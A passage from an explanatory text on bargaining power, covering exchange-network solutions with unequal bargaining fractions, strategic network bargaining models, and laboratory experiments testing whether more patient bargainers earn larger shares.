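These prices can't last if the parties are free to switch. The buyer who pays 80 and the seller who gets 64 would both gain by trading with each other at 72. Buyers prefer the impatient seller, so she can raise her price by threatening to change partners, and the patient seller has to lower hers. In Li's solution, both sell at the same price, which depends on the average discount factor on each side. Both averages here are 0.90, so the price is 70. The patient seller gets 10 less than she would bargaining alone, and the impatient one gets 6 more.

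Li's argument for a single price is convincing, but the argument for the level of that price is weaker. Li treats the sellers as one bargainer with their average discount factor, and treats the buyers the same way. Individual traders who compete with each other have no obvious reason to act as a bloc. With equal numbers on each side, no pair could gain by switching partners at any common price between 40 and 100, so the threat of switching doesn't by itself lead to 70.

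Unequal numbers of buyers and sellers can matter more than patience. Binmore and colleagues describe a model by Rubinstein and Wolinsky in which one seller faces two buyers who value the good equally and meets one of them at random in each round. As the rounds get shorter, she gets almost the whole surplus, although she is no more patient than the buyers.

### When the simple claim holds

The claim that patience brings a larger share can mean that a person gets more by becoming more patient, or that the more patient of two people gets more than the other. The first claim holds under weaker conditions. It is true if two people need each other's agreement and cannot easily find another partner, if the other side can recognise the change in patience, and if neither minds a delay in the near future more than an immediate one. For people with present bias, the relevant measure of patience is their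 willingness to wait one round. The first claim also survives a chance that either side is stubborn, since in Abreu and Gul's model, becoming more patient never leaves a bargainer worse off when the demands are held fixed.

The second meaning also requires the two sides to reply equally fast, make the same number of offers, and have similar attitudes to risk and similar reputations for stubbornness. Neither side can have an outside option good enough to set the price.

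## How do unequal powers work when bargainers are linked in a network?

In the earlier examples, the seller could fall back on a dealer whose price was fixed. In most markets the other buyers bargain too, and what each will pay depends on what they could get elsewhere. An exchange network models this as a graph whose nodes are people and whose links are possible deals, each worth a given amount that the two people can share. Bayati and colleagues mainly study networks in which each person can make at most one deal, as when each seller has one house and each buyer wants one. An outcome specifies who trades with whom and how each pair splits the value of its deal. Anyone without a deal earns nothing.

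### Stable and balanced outcomes

Suppose a and c can make a deal worth 2, c and d can make a deal worth 1, and a and d have no link. If c is the seller and we count money in units of 30, this is the sale with a second buyer who would pay up to 70.

An outcome is stable if no two people who are linked but not trading could both earn more by trading with each other, which means their combined earnings must be at least the worth of their link. In this network c must trade with a, because a can always outbid d. And c must earn at least 1, or else c and d could both gain from a deal. Stability therefore allows c to earn anything from 1 to 2.

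Balanced outcomes are the stable outcomes in which the two people in each deal gain equally over their best alternatives. A person's best alternative is the most they could keep by luring another neighbour away, given what that neighbour currently earns. Here d earns nothing, so c could keep up to 1 by trading with d instead, while a has no alternative. The surplus between a and c is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, and each gets half of it on top of their best alternative, so a earns 0.5 and c earns 1.5.

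This is Nash's solution with each bargainer's best alternative as the disagreement payoff, which conflicts with the outside-option principle. If a and c are equally patient and c is free to leave but under no pressure to, each gets 1 under that principle, because d can't offer c more than 1.

Some networks have no stable outcome. Suppose three people are all linked to each other and each link is worth 1. If two of them make a deal, one earns at most 0.5, and the third person, who has nothing, can offer that one more. Bayati and colleagues cite a general test by the economist Marilda Sotomayor. A stable outcome exists exactly when the highest possible total worth of all deals would stay the same if people could split their capacity between two partners, making a half-deal with each. In the three-person network, half-deals would raise the total from 1 to 1.5. If everyone is either a buyer or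 a seller, and links run only between the two groups, half-deals never raise the total, so a stable outcome always exists.

### A fraction for each link

To allow unequal power, Bayati and colleagues give each link its own split. If i and j trade, i gets a fraction r_ij of their surplus and j gets the rest. Let b_i be the best alternative of i, b_j that of j, and w_ij the worth of their link. Then i earns

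b_i + r_ij × (w_ij − b_i − b_j)

A stable outcome that meets this condition on every deal is an unequal-division solution. If every fraction is one half, it is a balanced outcome.

The fractions are bargaining-power weights, and they could come from patience. If c's discount rate is twice a's, person a gets two thirds of the surplus in the alternating-offers game when offers follow each other quickly. Person a then earns 0.67 and c earns 1.33. If a and c were the only two people, the same weight would give person a 1.33 and c 0.67. Whatever a's fraction is, c earns more than 1, because d's presence guarantees c 1 before a and c divide the rest.

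In a longer network, power on one link can affect earnings on another. Suppose A, B, C and D stand in a line, and the links A–B, B–C and C–D are worth 8, 6 and 2. In any stable outcome A trades with B and C trades with D, because those two deals are worth 10 together and a deal between B and C is worth only 6. But B and C can threaten to trade with each other, so together they must earn at least 6.

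Under equal division, C and D split their 2 equally. B could therefore give C 1 and keep 5 of the middle link's 6. That leaves a surplus of 3 in B's deal with A, so B earns 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 and A earns 1.5. Since B already earns more than the whole middle link is worth, C would gain nothing by luring B away and so has no advantage over D.

Now suppose C gets three quarters of the surplus with D. C then earns 1.5, so B would have to pay C more to leave D and could keep only 4.5. This weakens B's position against A, and A's earnings rise to 1.75 although A's own power hasn't changed.

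| Fractions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C gets 3/4 against D | 1.75 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A gets 3/4 against B | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the last row the effect runs the other way. A's greater power pushes B's earnings down to 5.6. C could now attract B and keep 0.4, which improves C's position against D, so D earns less despite having no link with A or B. Someone inferring power from earnings here would wrongly conclude that C was a tougher bargainer than D.

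Bargaining power can also have no effect. Suppose two buyers are each linked to the same two sellers, and every link is worth 1. In any stable outcome, both buyers earn the same amount, x, and both sellers earn 1 − x. Each buyer could switch sellers and still earn x, and each seller could switch buyers and still earn 1 − x. These alternatives add up to the full value of a deal, so there is no surplus to divide. Every x from 0 to 1 is therefore a solution, whatever fraction of the surplus each side's power would give it.

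According to Bayati and colleagues, unequal-division solutions exist exactly when stable outcomes do, whatever the fractions. Every solution pairs people to maximize the total worth of the deals, so the fractions don't affect who trades with whom, only how they divide the worth of each deal.

### How people could find the solution

The condition on each deal refers to earnings elsewhere in the network, which depend on earnings further away. Real bargainers know little beyond their own neighbours, so it isn't obvious that they would ever reach a solution. Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues (2009), in *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, showed that simple local adjustments lead to a balanced outcome whenever one exists. But their procedure settles who trades with whom first and divides the money afterwards, when the traders can no longer use the threat to go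 elsewhere. Bayati and colleagues let the pairs and the terms emerge together:

1. For each neighbour, everyone has an estimate of what they could earn elsewhere if they didn't trade with that neighbour. The estimates can start anywhere.
2. The two people on each link compare estimates. If the link is worth more than the two estimates together, each offers the other that person's estimate plus their fraction of the surplus. Otherwise, each offers whatever the link is worth beyond their own estimate, or nothing if it is worth less.
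3. Everyone replaces each estimate with the best offer they have received from anybody else, or moves it part of the way there.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the offers stop changing.

On the line A–B–C–D with equal fractions, suppose all estimates start at zero and everyone moves all the way in step 3. The best offer that each person receives develops as follows:

| Updates | A | B | C | D |
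|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 6.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 6.125 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.625 | 6.375 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, C's best offer comes from B, who sees 6 to share and splits it equally. B then uses the 3 it could get from C as leverage against A, and A's offer of 4 as leverage against C. From the first update on, C's best offer comes from D. After six updates, the offers match the balanced outcome.

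Moving only part of the way in step 3 keeps the estimates in some networks from swinging back and forth forever. With that precaution, the process always converges, whatever the starting estimates and the fractions, because a change in the estimates never grows from one round to the next. If no estimate differs by more than 0.1 between two starting points, none will differ by more than 0.1 a round later. When the best way of pairing people is unique, the final estimates also show who trades with whom, because the two people in each deal get their best offers from each other.

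The fractions can affect the process even when they don't affect the solution. In the market with two buyers and two sellers, suppose buyers get two thirds of every surplus and all estimates start at zero. The first offers give buyers 2/3 and sellers 1/3, and the process settles there. But if buyers start out expecting 0.2 and sellers 0.8, the estimates never change, and the buyers get 0.2. In this market, at least, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. Bayati and colleagues leave open whether their process favours some balanced outcomes over others in general.

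Unequal power makes the largest difference to speed. If no link is worth more than 1 and everyone moves halfway in step 3, then after 128 rounds every estimate is within 0.1 of the best offer that should replace it, for a network of any size and any fractions. With equal fractions, estimates that have nearly settled in this way are also close to a balanced outcome once the remaining error is small enough, and the number of rounds needed for the right pairs to form grows at most as the fourth power of the number of people. That number also grows as the best pairing's advantage over the next best shrinks, so bargaining can be slow even with equal power when two pairings are nearly tied.

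With unequal fractions, estimates can almost stop changing while they are still far from a solution. Bayati and colleagues construct networks in which the estimates change only slightly each round, even though someone's offer from outside their pair exceeds their partner's offer by at least 1. The change per round shrinks exponentially as the network grows, so the number of rounds needed doubles each time the network grows by a fixed number of people. This can happen in a market where sellers have only slightly more power than buyers.

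The result concerns the worst case, in networks built for the purpose and with chosen starting estimates, so an ordinary market with unequal power may not take this long. Bayati and colleagues quote Rochford and Crawford, two economists who worked on such markets in the 1980s, as saying that unequal powers seemed "to yield no new insights". That is roughly right about which solutions exist, but the result shows that unequal powers can make those solutions harder for people to find.

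Even the fast version assumes that people follow the rules and don't try to gain by misreporting. It is unclear how one person would learn another's best alternative, or when two people would stop adjusting and sign. Bayati and colleagues note that an impatient pair might settle early and leave, which would change everyone else's options. So although patience can enter the model through the fractions, nobody loses anything by waiting for more rounds.

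The model extends to more than one deal per person. If an employer with four vacancies fails to agree with one applicant, the employer would fill the place with the next-best candidate, so the employer's alternative to that applicant is the fourth-best offer from the others. Most of the results for equal fractions still hold in this case.

### Approximate and exact solutions

*An FPTAS for Bargaining Networks with Unequal Bargaining Powers* (Kanoria, 2010) gives a faster way to calculate unequal-division solutions. The method is an FPTAS, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the accuracy required. It first finds the best pairing and some stable division of each deal, both standard optimisation problems. It then keeps the pairs fixed and repeatedly moves each deal part of the way towards its correct division, given what the neighbours currently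 earn.

On the line, suppose C gets three quarters of the surplus with D and the starting division is (4, 4, 2, 0). This division is stable because B and C already earn the 6 they could make together. B could keep 4 by luring C, so A and B have a surplus of 4 to split equally, and B should earn 6 and A 2. C could keep 2 by luring B, so C and D have no surplus to divide and their shares stay the same. Moving halfway towards these shares gives (3, 5, 2, 0). The next step gives (2.5, 5.5, 1.875, 0.125), and further steps approach (1.75, 6.25, 1.5, 0.5).

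Moving at most halfway keeps every division stable. If B and C together earn 1 more than their link is worth, the full correction can lower each of their earnings by at most 1. Moving at most halfway lowers each by at most 0.5, so together they still earn at least as much as their link is worth. Kanoria shows that stability is essential, because the same adjustments can take exponentially long if they start from an unstable division.

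With links worth at most 1, the method gets every division right to within 0.1 after at most 128 steps, and to within 0.01 after about 12,700. Each further decimal place takes 100 times as many steps. This is accurate enough for dividing money, but the method never produces an exact answer. It also describes bargaining poorly, because it fixes the pairs at the start, as the procedure of Azar and colleagues does.

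When the fractions are equal, a method by the computer scientists Kleinberg and Tardos finds exact balanced outcomes in polynomial time, but the method doesn't carry over to unequal fractions. Kanoria left open whether any polynomial-time method could find exact unequal-division solutions. Bayati and colleagues conjectured in their preprint that the problem is computationally hard, but in the 2015 journal version they wrote only that "we may lose computability" when powers are unequal. No proof or refutation of the conjecture appears to have been published.

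### What a threat to leave is worth

All of these results assume that the other deals stay as they are while two people bargain, so they take each person's best alternative as given. Economists often make a similar assumption when they estimate bargaining weights for firms with several trading partners. In *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, Rong and Tang (2026) argue that this assumption makes some threats look better than they are.

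Rong and Tang's example is a line of four people in which every link is worth 1. The balanced outcome gives the people at the ends 1/3 each and the two in the middle 2/3 each. The second person gets 2/3 by threatening to leave the first and lure the third, which would give the second 1/3. But if the second person broke with the first, the second and fourth would compete for the third. In the only stable outcome, the third would then take everything and the second would get nothing. Because the threat isn't credible, Rong and Tang give everyone 1/2.

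Rong and Tang remove the link between two people who are bargaining, find a stable outcome of the remaining network, and use the earnings there as disagreement payoffs. On the line with links worth 8, 6 and 2, this lowers what B can get. Without the link to A, B must compete with D for C and can earn at most 4. In the bargain with A, B can then get at most that 4 plus half of the remaining 4, or 6, compared with 6.5 in the balanced outcome. Rong and Tang still add half of the surplus to a person's disagreement payoff, so they don't adopt the outside-option principle. They dispute only the size of the disagreement payoff. They also require equal splits, though their reasoning about credible threats doesn't rule out other fractions.

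### Deriving shares from offers

Strategic models specify who can make an offer to whom, and when, and derive the shares from equilibrium play. In *Bargaining in Stationary Networks*, Manea (2011) studies a game in which every link is worth 1. In each round, a link is chosen at random, and one of the two people it connects makes the other an offer. If they agree, they leave, and new people take their places. Everyone has the same discount factor, so differences in earnings come only from position in the network.

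Suppose c is linked to both a and d, and each link is worth 1. In a stable outcome, c gets everything, because a and d bid against each other until nothing is left for them. In Manea's game, as the players become very patient, c gets 2/3 and a and d each get 1/3 when they trade. a and d aren't driven down to zero because each can expect a later chance to trade with c's successor. Player c gets more because c bargains in every round, while a and d each bargain in only half of them.

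In this small network, shares depend on both patience and position. When rounds are short, c's share divided by a's share is twice a's discount rate divided by c's. With equal rates the ratio is 2. If c discounts at 10 per cent and the others at 5 per cent, the ratio is 1, so c's impatience cancels the advantage of being in the middle. In an unequal-division solution, c would keep the whole 1 however impatient c was, because competition between a and d leaves no surplus to divide.

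In larger networks, Manea takes a group of people who don't trade with each other and measures its weakness by its shortage ratio, the number of its trading partners divided by the number of its members. Suppose person 1 is linked to 3, 4 and 5, and person 2 to 4 and 5. Persons 3, 4 and 5 share two partners, so their ratio is 2/3. They get 2/5 each, and persons 1 and 2 get 3/5 each. If the link between 2 and 4 disappears, 3 and 4 can trade only with person 1. Their ratio falls to 1/2 and their share to 1/3 each, while person 1 gets 2/3, and 2 and 5 split equally. Person 3 gets less even though person 3's own links haven't changed.

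Elliott and Nava (2019), in *Decentralized bargaining in matching markets*, allow unequal power and don't replace people who leave. In each round, one person is selected at random and may make an offer to anyone still in the market. A person's probability of selection acts as their bargaining power, and everyone has the same discount factor. If each efficient pair bargained alone, very patient players would split their deal in proportion to these probabilities. They prove that an equilibrium with efficient pairs exists for sufficiently patient players exactly when these splits are stable. The theorem covers equilibria in which strategies depend only on who remains in the market.

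On the line A-B-C-D with links worth 8, 6 and 2, equal powers would give (4, 4, 1, 1). B and C would earn 5 together but could share 6, so these splits aren't stable and no such efficient equilibrium exists. If chance selects B three times as often as A, the splits are (2, 6, 1, 1), which are stable, and each pair bargains as though the other weren't there. B's threat to go to C adds nothing to B's earnings, in line with the outside-option principle. An unequal-division solution with the same fraction for B would count that threat and give B 7.25.

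Unequal power can therefore affect who trades with whom, unlike the fractions in an unequal-division solution. The inefficiency arises because alternatives can disappear. With equal powers, B can threaten to trade with C instead of A only until C and D agree. A has a reason to wait for that agreement, and B has a reason to trade with C first, which wastes 4 of the possible 10. Elliott and Nava find that people delay when they expect the market to change in their favour and make inefficient deals when they expect it to change against them.

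*Supplementary Appendix Commitment and (In)Efficiency* (Agranov and Elliott, 2020) reports an experiment that supports this account. The experiment linked four people in a line, with two strong players in the middle and a weak player at each end. Each weak player could share 20 with the neighbouring strong player, and the strong players could share 15, 25 or 30 with each other, depending on the version. In every version, the efficient outcome was for each strong player to trade with a weak one. For groups that paired efficiently, the table compares strong players' earnings with two predictions, both of which assume equal power.

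| Strong players' link | Balanced outcome | Rong and Tang's solution | Average earnings of strong players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.7 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 25 | 15 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 15 | 12.3 |

Balance overstates the value of a good alternative, most clearly in the first row, where the strong players' link made no difference. Rong and Tang's solution is closer but also too high when the link is valuable. The order in which people left explains part of the gap. When the link was worth 30, strong players averaged 12.9 if they were in the first pair to leave and 10.1 if they were in the second. The second pair no longer had an alternative and split their 20 almost equally.

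The efficient pairs often failed to form. When the link was worth 25 and a strong player made the first accepted offer, only about 17 per cent of groups ended up with the efficient pairs, compared with 97 per cent when a weak player made it. Elliott and Nava report that the kind of equilibria they study fit the experimental data substantially better than the standard alternatives. The experiment varied players' positions in the network, not their bargaining power, so it doesn't test the fractions. Kanoria cites a network experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which more patient people tended to earn more.

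## Do more patient bargainers get more in two-person experiments?

Patient people may also be richer or bolder than impatient ones, so it is hard to tell from their everyday deals how much patience alone earns them. In a laboratory, researchers can set what each bargainer loses by refusing an offer. Most have done this with a "shrinking pie", where the money on the table falls after each refusal. A few have kept the amount fixed and made people wait for it.

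### Shrinking pies

To give two players different discount factors, a researcher can let them divide 100 points in every round and cut what a point is worth after each refusal. If a point loses 40 per cent of its value to one player and 60 per cent to the other, their factors are 0.6 and 0.4. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, used shrinking pies in games of two or three rounds. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, repeated three of these games as closely as they could, with 50 students playing each:

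| Rounds | Proposer's factor | Responder's factor | Predicted first offer | Average first offer | First offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16% | 43.4% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 42.3% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 45.4% | 23% |

Each offer is the share proposed for the responder. In a two-round game, as in the two-round sale, the theory predicts an offer equal to the responder's discount factor. In a three-round game, the first proposer also makes the last offer, so the predicted offer is much lower. The students offered a little under half in all three games, so the match with the theory in the middle row seems to be luck.

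Ochs and Roth had also concluded that the equilibrium had little predictive power in their data, and that the first proposer had an advantage whether or not the theory predicted one. In the bottom row, for example, the theory predicts that the responder gets the larger share, but the average offer was below half.

The bottom two rows differ only in the responder's patience. Raising the responder's factor from 0.4 to 0.6 should have raised the offer by 20 percentage points, but it rose by only 3.1. The difference was significant in two of the four statistical tests Heggedal and McKay ran. Those two tests treat each student as independent, although the students played each other in groups of ten. The more cautious test compares group averages, of which there were only five per game, and puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about 22 per cent.

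Some of Ochs and Roth's players rejected an offer and then proposed a split that would have given them less money. Nobody who cared only about money would do this. Ochs and Roth found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier experiments, and they suggested that bargainers care about something besides money.

Another possibility is that people don't work backwards through the rounds. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, varied the number of rounds and found that first players consistently offered whatever the pie would be worth in the second round. Suppose the pie is worth 100, then 40, then 16. In a two-round game, the theory predicts an offer of 40. With a third round, the theory predicts 24, because the first player could get 16 in round 3 and the responder could therefore keep only 24 of the 40 in round 2. Players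 following this rule would still offer 40, because they consider only how much the pie shrinks after the first refusal. Equal division doesn't explain the offers in the experiment either.

Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal (1990), in *Two-person bargaining behavior in fixed discounting factors games with infinite horizon*, used constant discount factors and no last round, as in Rubinstein's game, so neither player had the advantage of making the last offer. Heggedal and McKay count this among the experiments in which behaviour did not respond to the discount factors. In those experiments, the most common offer was half, and responders sometimes rejected offers below half.

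### Starting from different expectations

Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, gave one player a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.8, again with no last round. A coin toss decided who made each offer. Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, simplify the problem so that player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's payoff equals 12. An equal split gives each player 4. If player 1 is more patient, the theory predicts 8 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, which corresponds to a bargaining-power weight of 2/3 for player 1. If player 2 is more patient, it predicts the equal split.

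The subjects first played eight practice games against a computer, which tried to get them used to one of these two outcomes. They then played 16 games against each other:

| Outcome in practice games | More patient player | Predicted payoffs | Player 1's average payoff against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | player 2 | 4 and 4 | stayed close to 4 |
| 8 and 2 | player 2 | 4 and 4 | started above 7 and fell steadily towards 4 |
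| 4 and 4 | player 1 | 8 and 2 | rose little, if at all |
| 8 and 2 | player 1 | 8 and 2 | stayed at around 7 |

Patience clearly affected the results. The groups in the second and fourth rows had the same practice and started with similar expectations, but player 1's share fell only when player 1 was less patient. In the third row, the theory predicts that a more patient player 1 who started from an equal split could double that payoff, but player 1 did not come close.

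Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson explain the results with a model in which players respond to recent agreements as if the next round will resemble the last. The model predicted rather well whether an opening proposal would be above or below the previous agreement. It could predict the size of the difference only after they added a tendency to refuse unequal offers. They conclude that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome.

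### A month or a week

When a shrinking pie stands in for delay, subjects have to do arithmetic, and Kim and colleagues doubt that this feels anything like waiting. The method also assumes a constant discount rate, which leaves out present bias. Manzini (2001), in *Time Preferences*, therefore first measured how her subjects valued delayed money, then had them bargain over two rounds. An agreement in the first round paid out the next day, and one in the second paid out a month later. Each proposer learned the opponent's measured discount factor.

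In theory, a proposer facing a discount factor of 0.9 should offer 90 per cent of the money, but opening offers were almost unrelated to the discount factors. Manzini's subjects cared when they were paid, but this did not affect how they bargained, whereas an ordinary shrinking pie did. The test was a hard one for the theory because it required proposers to give away most of the money because of a discount factor, which few people would do even if they understood it perfectly.

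Kim and colleagues gave otherwise similar people different waiting times instead of looking for patient and impatient people. They call this method effective discounting. At the University of California, Irvine, 348 students bargained in pairs over $50 in an alternating-offers game with no last round. The bargaining took minutes, but each refusal postponed the payment by a week for weekly bargainers and by a month for monthly bargainers. A monthly bargainer who agreed in round 3 would get the money two months later. The longest anyone waited was seven months.

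Weekly bargainers always faced monthly ones, and both knew the two schedules. The researchers randomly assigned who was weekly and who made the opening offer. Everyone played ten games with changing partners and was paid for one of them, chosen at random. After every refusal, the game had a 25 per cent risk of ending with nothing for either side. This risk gave everyone a reason to settle and kept the sessions short, but it also made differences in patience matter less.

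Weekly bargainers demanded 54.1 per cent of the money on average when they made the opening offer, and monthly bargainers 52.1 per cent, a difference of one dollar. The gap grew with experience, from 53.5 against 52.7 per cent in the first five games to 54.7 against 51.5 in the last five. Much of it arose because monthly bargainers proposed an equal split more often, 57 per cent of the time against 39 per cent for weekly bargainers. Weekly bargainers also did better among the proposals that their opponents accepted, so their higher demands were not simply being turned down.

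Kim and colleagues compared the whole distribution of demands and found that weekly demands were higher throughout, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. If each session's average counts as one observation, it would arise by chance about one time in 18. The effect is probably real, but the one-in-a-thousand figure treats games between the same people as independent.

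The monthly bargainers had the same attitudes to time as the weekly bargainers but lost more by refusing. In the theory, a discount factor measures patience in this sense, by how much a bargainer loses from delay. Because the two groups differed in that loss and not in their attitudes, the experiment can isolate its effect. But it doesn't show that people who are patient by temperament get better deals.

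### Money today

Two further versions of the experiment added a week's wait even to deals made in the first round. The table gives average opening demands as a percentage of the $50:

| Pairing | Bargainer | All ten games | First five | Last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different delays, first deal paid today | weekly | 54.1 | 53.5 | 54.7 |
| | monthly | 52.1 | 52.7 | 51.5 |
| Different delays, extra week for both | weekly | 53.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
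| | monthly | 53.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Both weekly, extra week for one | paid today | 51.9 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| | extra week | 53.3 | 53.9 | 52.7 |

In the middle pairing, nobody could get money the same day. A refusal still meant a longer wait for the monthly bargainer, so the weekly bargainer should have had the advantage, with or without present bias. Average demands were the same, but there were some signs of an advantage. Weekly bargainers refused equal splits more often than monthly ones (8 per cent of the time against 2 per cent), and among demands for more than half of the money, those from weekly bargainers were higher.

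Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra week may have made the difference between the schedules less noticeable. They add that without immediate payments a present-biased responder has less reason to give in, so opening demands should fall and leave less room for a gap. This second idea doesn't fit the data well, because demands across both types averaged about 53 per cent with and without the extra week.

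The last pairing tests directly for present bias. Each refusal delayed both players' payments by another week. If people discounted at a constant rate, one player's extra week of delay would make no difference, because it would reduce the value of every possible deal to that player in the same proportion. A present-biased player who could be paid today would be especially reluctant to refuse, and the opponent could exploit this. The players with the extra week demanded more, 53.3 per cent against 51.9, and refused equal splits more often, 8 per cent of the time against 2. The gap in demands shrank from 2.0 percentage points in the first five games to 0.8 in the last five.

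Fairness could produce the same result. An equal split in this version gives both players $25 but makes one of them wait a week, so the one who waits may feel entitled to a little more. Kim and colleagues reply that many players paid today would then have offered more than half. Only 9 per cent of these players' proposals did so in the first five games, and 4 per cent in the last five. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which delayed payments made people more generous, which would have the opposite effect on demands.

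This reply covers only one of the two players. Kim and colleagues point out that people tend to favour whichever idea of fairness suits them. A player who is paid today could think $25 each is fair, while a player who waits could sincerely think it isn't. The waiting players' demands are therefore weaker evidence of present bias than they first appear.

After the bargaining, the researchers also measured present bias in 228 of the subjects by asking them to choose between sooner and later payments of up to $10. They left out about 40 per cent of the answers, mostly because those answers were inconsistent or revealed no point of indifference. In the rest, the average extra discount for giving up money today was close to zero in every group. Either the standard measure missed these subjects' present bias, or their opponents were responding to a bias that they expected but that did not exist.

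Monthly bargainers with the extra week demanded 53.2 per cent against weekly bargainers with the extra week, while weekly bargainers who could be paid today demanded 51.9 per cent against the same type of opponent. Both steady discounting and the usual model of present bias predict the opposite. A model in which impatience keeps falling as payments get further away could fit these figures, but it could fit so many other patterns that this is weak evidence for it. The figures come from separate versions of the experiment, so the difference may also reflect how well people understood each one.

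### Three ways to make delay costly

Heggedal and McKay also ran their two- and three-round games with delayed payments in place of shrinking pies. In a third set of games, on the recruitment website Prolific, they delayed the bargaining itself, so that after a refusal the players had to come back a week later for the next round. They measured how much people discounted a week's and a month's delay in order to calculate what the theory predicts. The proposer's delay was a week per refusal in every game:

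| What was delayed | Rounds | Responder's delay | Predicted first offer | Average first offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 3 | a month | 10.9% | 44.5% |
| Payment | 2 | a month | 83.6% | 46.4% |
| Payment | 2 | a week | 87.0% | 49.5% |
| The talks | 3 | a week | 9.5% | 44.4% |
| The talks | 2 | a week | 89.3% | 45.6% |

The number of rounds again made almost no difference, although in theory it should decide nearly everything. Responders received 49.5 per cent when the delay was a week and 46.4 per cent when it was a month. This difference was significant in two of the four tests and just short of significance in the cautious comparison of group averages (p = 0.056).

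In the online games, both players always waited a week, so these games don't test whether the more patient player gets more. They do show how hard it is to use real waiting in an experiment. About half of the subjects dropped out, and a computer had to answer for them, based on responses in the laboratory games. The pie was also only $5.

Responders refused 28 to 36 per cent of first offers when payments were delayed, compared with 12 to 23 per cent when the pie shrank. Heggedal and McKay think this may be because a player facing a shrinking pie knows exactly how much the other side loses from a refusal, while a player facing a delay has to guess.

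### How large should the effect be?

Kim and colleagues make no numerical predictions, because they didn't control how much their subjects disliked waiting. The calculation below, which appears in neither paper, applies Heggedal and McKay's measured discount factors, 0.870 for a week and 0.836 for a month, to Kim and colleagues' game.

After a refusal the game continues with probability 0.75, so a weekly bargainer's factor per round is 0.75 × 0.870 = 0.6525 and a monthly bargainer's is 0.75 × 0.836 = 0.627. If both are risk-neutral and discount every round alike, Rubinstein's formula gives the opening demands:

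weekly: (1 − 0.627)/(1 − 0.6525 × 0.627) = 63.1 per cent

monthly: (1 − 0.6525)/(1 − 0.6525 × 0.627) = 58.8 per cent

The theory predicts a gap of 4.3 percentage points. The observed gap was not far below that, at 2.0 points over all ten games and 3.2 over the last five. The average demand was much further from the theory. Proposers demanded about 53 per cent instead of the predicted 61 or so, which means that most of the first proposer's predicted advantage was missing.

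The result for the gap depends on how one reads the measured factors. They fit steady discounting badly, because someone who discounts one week by 13 per cent should discount four weeks by about 43 per cent, and the measured figure is 16. Some other assumptions give these demands:

| Assumption | Weekly | Monthly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured factors, risk-neutral | 63.1 | 58.8 | 4.3 |
| Measured factors, utility is the square root of money | 68.8 | 66.3 | 2.5 |
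| Present bias fitted to the two measured factors | 65.6 | 60.2 | 5.4 |
| Weekly factor of 0.870, applied four times for a month | 79.3 | 48.3 | 31.0 |
| Observed, all ten games | 54.1 | 52.1 | 2.0 |
| Observed, last five games | 54.7 | 51.5 | 3.2 |

Allowing for risk aversion brings the predicted gap close to the observed one but makes the predicted level less accurate, because risk-averse responders are more eager to settle before the game breaks down. If people discounted at a steady 13 per cent a week, the predicted gap would be far larger than the observed one. The first three rows are more believable because they use people's answers about a month's delay as well as a week's.

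In Heggedal and McKay's games, making the responder more patient raised the average offer by 3.1 points, both with a shrinking pie and with delayed payments. The theory predicted a rise of 20 points with the shrinking pie and 3.4 with delayed payments. The close match with delayed payments calls for caution, because the bargainers did much the same thing in both games. They may have noticed which side had the advantage and moved a little in its favour, without working out how large the advantage was.

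### Why offers stay near half

Fairness is the obvious explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 per cent of opening proposals were equal splits. Responders accepted 94.5 per cent of these and only about 55 per cent of the other proposals. If enough responders dislike getting less than half, even a proposer who cares only about money has good reason to offer half. On Kim and colleagues' figures, a weekly bargainer who always opened with an equal split could expect to earn at least $23.88. Weekly bargainers' stronger position made them ask for more, but they earned only $23.76 on average.

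Kim and colleagues doubt that these demands were mistakes, because weekly bargainers proposed fewer equal splits with experience, from 44 per cent in the first five games to 34 per cent in the last five. Bargainers who were losing money by being greedy would be expected to propose more equal splits. Ten games may be too few for them to notice a difference of 12 cents.

A preference for fairness reduces the effect of patience but can't easily create one. The weekly and monthly groups were chosen at random, so both should have contained the same mix of fair-minded and selfish people. When a first-round deal pays both bargainers on the same day, an equal split favours neither.

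Binmore and Swierzbinski put more weight on learning. In their view, people arrive in the laboratory with habits of fair dealing that work well in everyday life, where they meet the same people again, and need time to learn that the game is different. They point to a computer simulation of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $40 and the other can only accept or refuse. Proposers started by offering about $33. Offers moved far from there only after some 5,000 rounds of trial and error, and eventually settled at $10. Experimenters commonly regard about ten rounds as ample time for learning.

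Binmore and Swierzbinski's model of the discount-factor experiment assumes that half the players start out committed to the outcome they are used to, and that most of these give it up after enough refusals. The model produces payoffs that resemble the observed ones, but to get this resemblance they assume that players give up an equal split much more slowly than an unequal one. After a refusal, a committed player has a 60 per cent chance of staying committed if the practice games were equal and a 20 per cent chance if they were not. Because the model assumes the special pull of the equal split, it can't explain where that pull comes from.

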